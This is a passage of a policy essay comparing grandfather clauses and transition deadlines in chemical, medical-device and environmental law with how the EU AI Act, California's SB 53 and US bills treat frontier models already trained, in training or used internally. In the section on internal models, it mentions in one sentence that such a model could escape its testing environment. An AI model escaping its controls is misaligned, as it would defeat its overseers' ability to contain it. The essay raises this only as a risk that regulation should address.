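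Later findings make it unlikely that EPA restricted so few existing chemicals because few were dangerous. In January 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Completes Risk Evaluation for Five Phthalates*, the agency concluded that five phthalates, which manufacturers use mainly to soften plastics, posed an unreasonable risk in certain uses. Such results show that dangerous products stayed on the market for decades without a finding against them. Because EPA started with chemicals it already suspected, the results don't show how many of the remaining thousands are harmful.

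### The 2016 reform and the backlog

Congress rewrote the Act in June 2016, mainly to strengthen EPA's power over existing chemicals. The agency must now set priorities, evaluate the risks of the chemicals it selects and regulate any unreasonable risk. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* puts the limit for all three stages at seven years. EPA began with ten chemicals, including asbestos and several industrial solvents, and then had to designate at least 20 more as high priority.

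Even on schedule, an agency that finished 20 chemicals every seven years would need 350 years to deal with the first thousand. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that EPA had defined the scope of the first ten evaluations on time but then missed all but one of the later deadlines for them. GAO attributed part of the delay to poor workforce planning.

Ten years after the reform, much of the work is unfinished or under revision. In its forecast for 2026, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell counted 38 chemicals at some stage of evaluation or regulation. Later in the year, the firm's *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane* reported that EPA had not finished its rules for six of the first ten chemicals and was reconsidering its rules for four. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* adds that EPA must propose rules for 14 chemicals and that a court has ordered it to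 complete ten evaluations by 31 December 2026.

EPA is also changing how it measures risk. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes Final Risk Evaluation for 1,3-Butadiene* explains that a 2024 rule stops the agency from assuming that workers wear protective equipment, while a proposed replacement would let it consider that equipment. A chemical could look safer under the proposed rule even if neither the chemical nor the workplace had changed.

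The exemption created the backlog, but the burden of proof, the asbestos ruling and a shortage of staff helped preserve it. The reform dealt mainly with EPA's legal powers and duties, and the agency still cannot keep up.

The backlog is a closer parallel to AI products built on frontier models than to the models themselves, because there are many such products and the government has no information about most of them. But testing should be faster for AI, since a developer can test its own model in far less time than a laboratory needs to establish whether a chemical causes cancer.

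### Medical devices and approval by resemblance

American medical device law also let exempt products serve as the standard for new ones. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, devices already on sale could stay on the market. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could later require full safety evidence for the riskiest types, but it took decades to do so for some of them. To avoid giving existing manufacturers an advantage, the law also let a company sell a new device by showing that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The FDA calls this route clearance to distinguish it from approval, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

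Manufacturers can get a new device cleared by comparing it with one that was itself cleared by comparison. A series of small changes can therefore connect a modern implant to a product from before 1976 that no regulator ever assessed for safety. The FDA can and often does ask for performance data, but the US Supreme Court observed in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the clearance process is focused on equivalence, not safety.

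Recall counts are weak evidence against clearance. Critics often point out that most serious recalls involve cleared devices, but most of the devices that the FDA reviews take that route. Recall rates per device would be a better measure, but the law requires full approval for the riskiest devices, so cleared devices could have a lower rate even if the review did nothing. A convincing study would have to compare devices of the same type and risk that reached the market by different routes, and the law leaves few such cases. Recalls also undercount problems, because doctors and patients don't report all of them.

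The European Union chose a transition period instead and has repeatedly extended it. A 2017 regulation set stricter requirements for medical devices and gave manufacturers with certificates under the older directives until May 2024 at the latest to obtain new ones. The regulation took effect in 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. By 2023, there were too few certification bodies to handle the applications and hospitals were worried about shortages, so the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. It has also extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests.

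The European devices had passed a review under the older rules, so the extensions prolonged a weaker standard rather than leaving devices unexamined. The effect on patients is hard to judge because the extensions kept on sale some devices that would have failed the new review and some that hospitals needed and could not have replaced in time. Manufacturers that had paid early for new certificates had to compete with others that had waited.

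Of the three cases, medical devices are the closest to software, and many devices contain it. Like device makers, AI developers release products as a series of versions, each similar to the last. If a law let developers pass review by showing that a new model resembled one already on sale, an untested legacy model could become the standard for its successors. Resemblance is also a poor guide to the safety of a frontier model, because a model with the same design and a longer training run may have abilities that the earlier one lacked.

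The European experience is even more relevant, because a transition period for AI models would need enough qualified auditors to finish the work before it ended. The 2023 extension included one useful safeguard, which stopped most companies from keeping their old certificates by doing nothing. To qualify for the extension, most manufacturers had to apply for the new certificate by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a certification body by that September.

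## Projects under way when the rules arrive

Regulators can also use application deadlines, like the one for European device makers, to sort projects that are still unapproved, unfinished or unreleased at the cut-off date. These projects are harder to deal with than finished products because a review can still change the design of a half-built plant, but changes become more expensive with each month of construction.

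### Four ways to date a project

A law can exempt a project if, by the cut-off date, its developer has applied for permission, started work, received consent or begun operating. Suppose a review requirement takes effect on 1 January 2026. In June 2025, a company applied to build a power station, and in October it began clearing the site under a separate permit. It received consent for the station in March 2026 and expects to generate electricity from 2029.

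| What must have happened by the cut-off date | Result for this power station | How people could exploit the test |
|---|---|---|
| Application filed | Exempt | The developer files a vague application early |
| Work begun | Exempt | The developer digs a token trench |
| Consent given | Reviewed | Officials hurry favoured projects through |
| Operation started | Reviewed | The developer opens before the plant is ready |

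The station's effects on its surroundings are the same in every row. The operation test subjects the most projects to review, but some will be within weeks of opening, when a review can change very little about the design. The filing test exempts the most projects, including those that exist only on paper and would be the cheapest to change.

### Applications pending at a European deadline

The 1985 directive on environmental assessment gave national governments until 3 July 1988 to bring it into their own law. It had no rule for applications pending on that date, so the Court of Justice had to work one out.

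Germany's law took effect on 1 August 1990, two years after the European deadline of July 1988, and exempted any project that officials had already announced to the public. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bund Naturschutz in Bayern e.V. and Richard Stahnsdorf and others* (1994), an environmental group and 41 other plaintiffs, mostly farmers, challenged the approval of two sections of a new Bavarian highway. The highways department had applied for consent in September 1988 and November 1989, after the deadline but before the German law took effect. The Court ruled that Germany could not exempt the road, because a government could otherwise extend the deadline by missing it. It did not decide what should happen to applications filed before the deadline.

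*Commission of the European Communities v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995) settled which date determines whether a project was already under way when the rules arrived. The case concerned a new 500-megawatt block at the Grosskrotzenburg power station. The company had applied on 26 July 1988, 23 days too late to be exempt from the new rules. Germany argued that the procedure had begun in May 1987, when officials started advising the company on its application, and that a series of meetings had followed. The Court held that only the date of the formal application counts, not informal contacts, even if they concern the content of the application.

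This rule is easy to apply because anyone can look up when an application arrived. But a company that spent a year preparing a careful application could miss an exemption that a less careful competitor got by filing a few weeks earlier.

The Court's *Burgemeester en wethouders van Haarlemmerliede en Spaarnwoude and Others v Gedeputeerde Staten* (1998) explained that earlier applications were exempt because adding new requirements partway through would have further slowed approval procedures that were already complex. The directive mainly covers large projects that take a long time to complete. This administrative concern is reasonable, but the exemption protects the projects whose effects are likely to be largest.

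The Court did not extend that reasoning to the Dutch case, which concerned a port and industrial zone of about 6.5 square kilometres west of Amsterdam. The project had first appeared in a 1968 zoning plan, and the only work since then had been to raise part of the perimeter with sand. When the municipality adopted a new plan in 1992, Dutch law exempted the port from assessment because it had been in earlier plans. The Court ruled that the port needed an assessment because nobody had used the old consent and the authorities had started a new procedure after the deadline.

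When a project needs several permits in succession, the application that counts is the one that starts the first stage, according to a 2013 judgment included in the European Commission's *Environmental Impact Assessment of Projects* (2022), a digest of the Court's rulings. A developer that applied before the rules arrived therefore keeps the exemption through later stages of the same procedure, but loses it by starting a new procedure.

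### Old permissions and renewed permits

Conygar Quarry in England received permission to operate in 1947, when the government was approving mines quickly to supply post-war building. The quarry later fell dormant. Delena Wells bought a house in 1984 on the road that divides its two halves, and quarrying briefly resumed in June 1991. A British law passed that year required owners of these old permissions to register them or lose them. Owners of dormant sites also had to obtain new operating conditions before restarting. In 1997 the government set 54 conditions for Conygar without considering whether the quarry needed an environmental assessment.

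Britain argued that it was only regulating the details of something it had approved half a century earlier. The Court of Justice of the European Communities rejected this in *Wells* (2004). The owners would have had no right to dig without the new decisions, so the decisions amounted to a new consent, and the authorities had to consider an assessment. British law had made this possible by causing unused permissions to lapse. A legislature worried about old, unreviewed permissions can do the same, and the holders who still want them will come forward.

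The *Wells* judgment also covered projects approved in stages. Officials should assess such a project's effects at the main decision, and may leave an effect until a later stage only if they could not have identified it earlier.

Renewing a permit for something already in operation does not always require an assessment. Brussels Airport had been open for decades when Flemish law began to require an environmental permit in 1999. In 2004 the authorities renewed the permit without an assessment, having refused the airport's request to expand. Neighbours and the Brussels regional government sued. In *Brussels Hoofdstedelijk Gewest v Vlaams Gewest* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a "project" under the directive means building work or some other physical intervention, so a renewal that involves neither does not require an assessment. But the Court later held that extending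 the life of the Doel nuclear plant was a project, because it involved major works.

The ruling left the airport's neighbours with one possible argument. If the airport had carried out significant works without an assessment since the directive took effect, the authorities had to correct this when they renewed the permit, and had to consider the combined effect of all the works. This stops a developer from avoiding assessment by dividing a large expansion into small pieces.

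Aircraft make as much noise under a renewed permit as under a new one, and a renewal is a convenient time to set stricter conditions. National authorities can do more than the directive requires. Brussels Airport's *Environmental Permit* reports that independent experts assessed the airport's impact for the renewal due in July 2024, although the airport had not asked for more runway capacity or night flights.

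### Assessing Derrybrien after the fact

At Derrybrien in western Ireland, the authorities approved a 70-turbine wind farm without the assessment the directive required. A landslide occurred there in 2003, according to the Irish Times' *State fined €5m over Co Galway wind farm*. In July 2008 the Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken the law. Ireland then created a procedure for assessing such projects retrospectively, but neither the wind farm's operator nor the government started it.

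The European Commission took Ireland back to court. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties for failing to comply* (2019), Ireland argued that the permits had become final under national law and that the operator was entitled to rely on them. The Court held that neither point excused the government from carrying out an assessment. It fined Ireland €5 million, plus €15,000 for each further day of delay. The Commission had requested €12,264 a day, according to the opening of the full judgment, *European Commission v Ireland* (2019).

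The operator applied for retrospective consent in August 2020. The planning board refused it in February 2022, finding no exceptional circumstances that justified approval, according to Galway Daily's *EU Commission confirms daily fines for Derrybrien wind farm ending*. The owner closed the wind farm for good the following month, according to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*. The fines paid had reached €15.98 million by December 2022, according to a statement to the Irish parliament that month (Oireachtas, 2022). A last instalment of €1.245 million brought the total to about €17.2 million.

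The ruling was slow to have any effect, as the wind farm operated for more than 13 years after the first judgment. The daily fines probably helped, since the operator applied within a year after they began. But the Irish state paid the fines, and it owned the operator's parent company. A government has less control over a private developer and would need a way to penalise it directly. Closing the wind farm also meant losing its renewable electricity. A proper assessment before construction might have prevented that loss by leading the developer to move or redesign the project.

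The European Commission digest sets out the Court's limits on late assessments. These assessments must remain exceptional and must not give developers a way around the rules. They must cover the harm a plant has done since it was completed as well as its future effects, and the authorities may have to change or withdraw the permit as a result. A country can set a deadline, such as three years, for lawsuits against a permit, but it cannot treat the project as properly assessed just because the deadline has passed. An operator who followed national rules that turn out to be unlawful may be able to claim compensation from the state.

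The Court has been more lenient towards developers who tried to comply. In a 2017 Italian case, companies had tried to arrange an assessment, but the authorities had refused because of national rules that later proved unlawful. The plants also stopped operating. The Court accepted a late assessment in those circumstances.

### The American test

American courts put less weight on dates. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to assess major actions that could significantly affect the environment, including approval of some private projects. An agency may have to update its assessment when new information emerges.

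In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered Elk Creek Dam in Oregon, which the Army Corps of Engineers had about one-third built. Opponents had new evidence that the dam could harm fish and water quality. The Court held that, even after construction has started, an agency must update its assessment if major work remains and new information shows that this work would have significant effects the agency has not yet considered. The Corps still won the case because the justices deferred to its conclusion that the new evidence was not significant enough to require an update.

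*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) shows that the duty to update an assessment ends once the agency has completed the action it assessed. Environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to update its assessment of a land-use plan in Utah because many more people were driving off-road vehicles there. The Court ruled that the federal action was the approval of the plan, which the bureau had completed years earlier. Although the vehicles were still doing damage, the bureau had no decision left to make under the plan unless it chose to amend it.

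This approach makes more sense than a fixed date in one respect, because it requires a review for as long as the review could change the project. Its weakness is that the agency that wants to finish the dam also judges whether the new evidence matters.

Changes since 2025 have made that weakness worse. In April 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, withdrew its government-wide regulations, including the one on when agencies must update an assessment. The duty to update now depends on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute and on each agency's own procedures. The next month, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court also told judges to give agencies substantial deference over the scope and detail of their assessments. The *Marsh* test still applies, but an agency that dismisses new evidence now has less reason to fear a lawsuit.

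The withdrawal came while many agencies were in the middle of reviews under the old regulations. The Council advised them to consider following those regulations voluntarily until they had finished.

### A training run that began before the law

Suppose a developer starts training a frontier model in October, a review law takes effect in January, and the developer plans to release the model in May. Not all four tests for a power station apply to this case.

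Training runs have no filing date, because developers do not apply for permission to train. A government could create one by requiring registration. If the government followed the Grosskrotzenburg ruling, earlier conversations with officials about a planned model would not count as a filing. Training runs have no official consent date either, since the only approval comes from the company's own managers, and outsiders cannot easily check when they gave it.

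A test based on when work began would exempt a model already under way when the rules arrive, but it would be easy to abuse. Developers gather data and run small experiments for months before the main training run, so lawyers could argue over when work began. A developer could also start a run just before the cut-off date and keep training the same model for a year.

Release is the most practical of the four dates, and an exemption for unfinished runs is hard to justify. The Court of Justice spared pending applications because large construction projects had already spent years in complex approval procedures. A training run usually takes months, and in most places it has no approval procedure to disrupt. The American test also weighs against an exemption, though only by analogy, because the environmental statute covers federal decisions, not private ones. The developer in this example must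 still decide whether to continue training, whether to let its staff use the model and whether to release it. Test results could affect all three decisions, and evaluators can examine a partly trained version without stopping the run.

If the law requires developers to assess their plans before training, a developer already partway through training when the law takes effect cannot comply. The law could instead require that developer to complete the assessment by a fixed date, or before the model's first use if that is sooner. Even a developer that assessed its plans on time would need to test the finished model, because some abilities only become apparent during or after training. The *Wells* judgment similarly allows officials to assess an effect later if they could not have identified it at the start.

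### How current laws treat unfinished models

California's SB 53 has no exemption for training that began before 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company can therefore have duties under the law before its model is finished. The law's transparency report is due at deployment, regardless of when training started.

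The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill introduced in July, uses almost the same words but leaves a possible gap because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the bill might not cover a company training its first frontier model until the run passes that threshold. Courts would probably reject that reading, since it would leave the words about initiating training with almost no effect. California's statute avoids the problem by including developers that intend to use that much computing power. Established developers would be covered under either reading because of the models they have already trained.

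Under another provision of the bill, starting a year after enactment, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, even if the training run was already in progress or the model had been finished years before. But the statement would contain only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the penalty for not having one would be only $10,000 a day. The requirement would do little for safety and would mainly help the government identify which companies are training and running these models.

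The EU AI Act sets a computing threshold for the most powerful models. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it, which can happen during training. The Act gives developers extra time to comply for models released before August 2025, but not for models that were unfinished then.

### Models that never leave the company

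A developer can also finish a model and keep it for its own staff. Under a test based on release, such a model stays outside the law indefinitely, whether the developer trained it before or after the cut-off date. The same reasoning would not exempt a power station that supplies only its owner's factory, because the station is still operating and its smoke still reaches the neighbours. An internal model can likewise cause harm outside the company if it escapes its testing environment or is stolen.

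The FRONTIER bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could therefore use a model internally for years, and let outside evaluators test it, without having to publish a transparency report. Similarly, the EU Act's main duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, and the Act excludes earlier research, testing and development. Its recitals, however, treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the model is essential to a service the company sells.

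According to National Law Review, California requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Because the duty recurs, it applies to an internal model regardless of when the company trained or first used it. Illinois's new law has a similar requirement.

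The developer assesses itself in these summaries, and the state may receive them weeks after staff began using the model, so they are not pre-deployment reviews. The US House of Representatives bill would keep the quarterly summaries and also have a licensed private organisation assess how well the largest developers manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The organisation would report to the government at least every six months. The bill would also require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, but not to wait for the outside organisation's opinion before using it.

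Neither the Californian law nor the federal bill covers a company with a powerful model but little revenue. California's reporting duty applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, counting affiliates. The bill's duty would apply to companies with $50 million in revenue over three years that also spend at least $1 billion on AI development. Its outside assessments would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company that kept its only model in-house and had nothing else to sell could spend several billion dollars on training and still owe the government no report on internal use. A threshold based on computing power or spending alone would include it.

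## Cut-off dates in AI law

AI laws treat systems already in use in three ways. Some grandfather a system until somebody changes it significantly, and some set a deadline at the end of a transition period. Others have a comply-or-stop rule, which makes it unlawful to keep using the system after a certain date unless it meets the new requirements.

A company that misses a compliance deadline has broken the law and may be fined, but its system can stay in use while the regulator investigates. Under a comply-or-stop rule, which can have the same date, continuing to use a non-compliant system is itself the offence, so the user must act without waiting for an order. US federal agencies are subject to such a rule for their own high-impact AI, unless they have a waiver.

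### Article 111 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses all three designs. Its provisions for existing systems are in Article 111. The European Parliament and the Council amended that article in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744). The table follows the amended wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the official consolidated text.

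| Existing systems | On the market or in use before | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI components of large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| High-risk systems for private users | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Nothing until a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant change in design |
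| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

None of these concessions covers the practices that the Act bans outright, to which the comply-or-stop design applies. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have included using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Anyone using a system for either purpose must stop, however old the system is.

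The first paragraph of Article 111 concerns databases that border, police and asylum authorities share across the EU, such as the Schengen Information System. Other EU laws require periodic evaluations of these databases, and the evaluators must take the AI Act's requirements into account. They may therefore find some problems well before the end of 2030.

The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the August 2027 cut-off for database components. An AI component that goes into service in October 2027 therefore misses the cut-off but is in use before most high-risk duties begin in December. If it counts as high-risk, it probably falls under the rule for public authorities and must comply by August 2030, five months sooner than components installed before the cut-off.

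The paragraph on generated content is new. The Act requires providers (companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name) to make AI-generated output detectable by software. Providers of existing systems had four months to comply, until 2 December 2026. The short deadline makes sense because a provider can usually add a watermark or label as the system produces its output, without rebuilding the model. But a developer cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

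### Sixteen more months of exempt products

The exemption for high-risk systems is the most generous, and the amendment changed it the most. Under the original Act, it covered systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

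The cut-off for the exemption also moved, because Article 111 now ties it to the date when Chapter III, the part of the Act on high-risk systems, begins to apply. This wording is imprecise because sections of that chapter begin to apply on different dates, and one has applied since August 2025. The recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, make it fairly clear that the relevant date is when the high-risk requirements begin to apply.

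The European Union justified the delay by saying that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule. Those are good reasons to start the duties later, but they do not obviously justify letting products that enter the market during the delay stay exempt indefinitely. Parliament and the Council could have postponed the duties and kept August 2026 as the cut-off date, which would have given vendors of those products until December 2027 to comply.

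Vendors can reply that they cannot design for unfinished standards and that refitting a product afterwards is expensive. But a vendor that launches in 2027 has known the main requirements since 2024 and can plan for them. The later date also creates the rush to qualify that Shavell warned about, because in December 2026 vendors still have a year to get a product onto the market before the cut-off.

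### What one early sale can cover

Recital 39 of the amending regulation also extends the exemption to later units of the same "type and model" if the provider lawfully sold at least one unit of the high-risk system before the cut-off date. The provider can keep selling them without further certification as long as the design remains unchanged.

The American clean-air exemption covered boilers that already existed. A rule like recital 39 would have let manufacturers keep building new boilers to a 1970s design and selling them without scrubbers.

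The recital is defensible for physical goods. Without it, two identical machines from the same production line could have different legal status because one left the warehouse a week later, and the manufacturer might have to scrap unsold stock. The concern about unsold stock does not apply to software. Recitals also guide courts without overriding the articles, and Article 111 mentions neither units nor types. A court could still reach the same result as the recital, since the word "system" can mean a product line as well as a single copy.

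A unit of software is hard to define. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available in the EU, and "putting into service" as supplying it for first use to the organisation that will use it, or for the provider's own use. These definitions were written with supply in mind, and both events are easy to date when a manufacturer ships a machine. But a company that runs software on its own servers hands nothing over, so a unit could be each customer's contract, each installation or the entire service.

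For standard hosted software, it makes little difference whether each contract or the whole service counts as a unit, because later customers get an exempt system either way. Suppose a provider has one European customer in November 2027 and signs up a hundred more in 2028. If each contract is a unit, recital 39 covers the later ones. If the whole service is one unit, it was already on the market and the new customers are only gaining access to it.

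The choice matters more when a provider adapts its product to each customer. A provider might retrain a hiring model on each employer's past decisions, so that each employer's system ranks candidates differently. If these systems all count as one type, the exemption covers systems that did not exist on the cut-off date.

The Act does not define "type", or "model" in the sense of a product model. Comparing a system's intended purpose and main design features with those on the cut-off date would be a more workable test than checking its name, version number or exact parameters. A test based on the name would be too broad, because a provider can keep the name and replace everything behind it. Version numbers have the same weakness, since the provider chooses them. If the parameters had to match exactly, every retraining would create a new type, so that test would be too narrow.

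Deciding whether a system has changed significantly since the cut-off date requires evidence of what it was like then. Many providers update hosted software every few weeks, so an inspector in 2029 may find nothing left of the 2027 version. The law could require providers that want the exemption to keep a dated copy of the system and its test results. Without these records, regulators will have trouble establishing whether the design has changed at all, let alone whether a change is significant.

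### A hiring tool first sold in March 2027

Suppose that in March 2027 a company starts selling software that ranks job applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use under the Act, so the company would normally have to manage the software's risks, document how it works, allow for human oversight and assess its compliance before selling it.

| Buyer | Original cut-off date, 2 August 2026 | Amended cut-off date, 2 December 2027 |
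|---|---|---|
| Private employer | The tool must comply from its first sale | Exempt until a significant change in design |
| Public authority | The tool must comply from its first sale | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |

The tool would have counted as a new product under the original date, regardless of who bought it, but under the amended date it is a legacy system. A private employer that first buys it in 2029 can use it without the high-risk safeguards if the tool's design has not changed significantly. A rival tool launched in January 2028 must have those safeguards from the start, even if it works in the same way.

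A public authority that buys the tool in March 2027 can use it for three years and five months before it has to comply. The amendment delayed the start of the high-risk duties but kept the 2030 deadline, which cut the time between them from four years to 32 months. Stricter treatment of public authorities is sensible because people who need a benefit or a permit cannot go elsewhere. But job applicants rejected by a private employer's software may never learn that it was used, and they have no more control over it than people applying to a public authority.

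The deadline applies to systems "intended to be used by public authorities", which is hard to apply to a product sold to both public and private buyers. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A vendor could describe its tool as software for private companies, then dispute whether the deadline applies when a city council buys it. A vendor that openly sells to both public authorities and private companies will have to produce a compliant version by 2030, and may find it cheaper to give all its customers that version. The public-sector deadline would then also help people applying to private companies.

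Other laws still apply to an exempt tool, including those on discrimination and data protection. An applicant who suspects bias can use these laws, but only after the harm has occurred and without the documentation that the AI Act would have required.

### General-purpose models released before August 2025

Older general-purpose models have a clear deadline, which the 2026 amendment did not change. By then, their providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though providers of some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that providers of newer models must publish the summary on release. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, and their providers must also evaluate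 the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good security.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) do not require providers of older models to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material if this is not possible for past actions, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. A provider that relies on any of these exceptions must clearly disclose and justify it in its copyright policy and its summary of training content.

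Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the guidelines with an earlier draft and finds the final version clearer about what providers of older models must do and disclose. The provider still makes the first judgement about what is possible or disproportionate. The Act requires providers to publish the training summary and to have a copyright policy, but not to publish that policy, so outsiders may see only part of the justification.

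The choice of those two documents suggests the European Commission was mainly thinking about copyright and missing records. A developer may have lost its list of the websites it copied, or have no reliable way to remove one author's books from a finished model. The concession does not mention the duties to evaluate a powerful model and reduce its risks. If an older model helps people plan cyberattacks, its developer may be able to argue that retraining is impossible, but would still have to use other measures, such as filters, monitoring or restricted access.

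Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, request safeguards, have a model recalled and impose fines. The guidelines do not specify how far it can use these powers against an older model before that model's compliance deadline. A court might reasonably conclude that the Commission cannot fine a provider for failing to meet a duty before it is due, but can still act against a serious danger.

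The guidelines also define "the same model" very broadly. In the European Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and everything its provider does to it afterwards is further development of the same model. Orrick points out that under the draft, a provider's own changes could have created a new model. The Commission says it chose the broad definition because it is hard to separate one model from the next when developers keep merging, compressing and retraining them.

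This definition usefully keeps developers of new models responsible for assessing risks after each update, but it also extends the transition period for older models to their later versions. A developer that released a model in June 2025 could retrain it in 2026, make it far more capable, and apparently still have until August 2027 to comply. Only a new large training run would produce a new model, which would not get the extra time.

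A fixed deadline limits the damage, because the older models and all their later versions must comply in August 2027. The same definition would do much more harm if regulators used it to interpret "type" for high-risk systems. A provider could then keep rebuilding a hiring tool and argue each time that it was the product it had sold in 2027. However, the guidelines cover only general-purpose models and are not binding. The Court of Justice makes the final decision on both questions.

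Developers with unfinished or unreleased models in August 2025 got no such extra time, but the Commission was lenient towards them. It invited those that expected difficulties to explain how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration to companies about to release their first model with systemic risk. It also had no power to enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. In practice, developers of new models could break the rules for a year without being fined, while most of the rules did not apply to developers of older models for two years.

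### Canada's rolling deadlines

Canada has had to solve the same problem several times for its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs software that federal departments use to make or support administrative decisions, such as whether somebody qualifies for a benefit. Departments must assess a system's impact before deploying it.

The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Older systems were exempt until departments changed them. Under the government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments are to treat an older system as new if they modify its scope or functionality in a way that could affect the decision.

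In April 2023, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* added requirements with deadlines instead of a cut-off date. Departments had six months to bring new systems into line and a year for existing ones. Under the directive's wording, a system from 2021 had to meet the new requirements by April 2024, while an unmodified system from 2018 remained outside the directive altogether.

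According to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a consultancy's guide, the government later set another deadline, requiring systems from before 24 June 2025 to comply by 24 June 2026. If the 2020 starting date still applies, the oldest systems remain exempt.

Every time a government revises its rules, the systems that met the previous version become legacy systems. Canada has handled this well for systems already covered by the directive by giving them a year to comply with each revision. AI rules will need frequent revision, and a similar standing grace period would spare legislators from negotiating a new exemption with every update. But Canada was regulating its own departments, which it can instruct to comply. Private companies are likely to resist a rule that automatically applies every future requirement to products they have already sold.

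### Existing models in American bills

Two US Senate bills proposed a federal review of frontier models without mentioning models already on the market. Whether the bills covered those models therefore depends on the wording of the duties.

Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) in December 2024. It would have set up a review office in the Department of Commerce. Anyone "seeking to deploy" a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the office the results. The office would have had 90 days to complete any review it chose to carry out, and could have prohibited deployment. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended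 in January 2025.

The phrase "seeking to deploy" may not cover a company that has already released a model. If it does not, existing models would have been permanently exempt, with no provision for later changes. But the bill defined deployment as releasing a model, selling it or otherwise providing access to it, and a company that hosts a model provides access to new customers every day. The government could have argued that each new customer was a new deployment.

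The bill's definition also covered models that are "accessible to users in the United States", which describes a released model better than one awaiting review. A literal reading would have defeated the bill's purpose, so a court would probably have included models that were about to become accessible. The Secretary of Commerce could have issued regulations on timing, and might have used them to set a date for existing models. Leaving a decision this important to regulations would have invited lawsuits from companies with popular models on the market.

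The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is much stricter about existing models. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data or model parameters on request. It defines a developer to include anyone who owns a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the duty would apply to a company whose only such system is years old. Nobody could deploy a system without meeting these duties, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026.

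If providing access to a hosted model counts as deployment, a company that refused to take part would have to switch the model off or pay the fine. The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, but the bill has no transition period, so companies might be legally required to join the programme before it existed.

However, the bill gives the department no power to block a model because of a bad result. The department would report the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them, but an existing model could do badly in every test and remain on sale. The bill avoids the legacy gap in S.5616, but its review is weaker.

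The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, was more explicit when planning a licensing scheme for frontier AI. Someone working on the plan wrote that it would exempt open-weight models already in circulation because recalling them was intractable. The aim was to stop developers from releasing more capable ones. The plan also included a fast-track exemption for models that met the technical definition of frontier AI but were clearly not dangerous.

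That is a good reason not to order a recall, but a weaker reason to exempt these models from every rule. Many people use them through companies that run them on their own servers, and those companies can add safeguards or stop offering the model. A law could give the companies a deadline to do one or the other without requiring anything of people who keep a copy on their own computer.

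## Changes that end exempt status

An exemption covers an existing system as it was on the cut-off date, but owners keep repairing, updating and extending their systems. If no change could end the exemption, the owner of an exempt power plant could replace the whole plant piece by piece without ever facing a review. Every exemption of this kind therefore needs a rule for how much change ends it.

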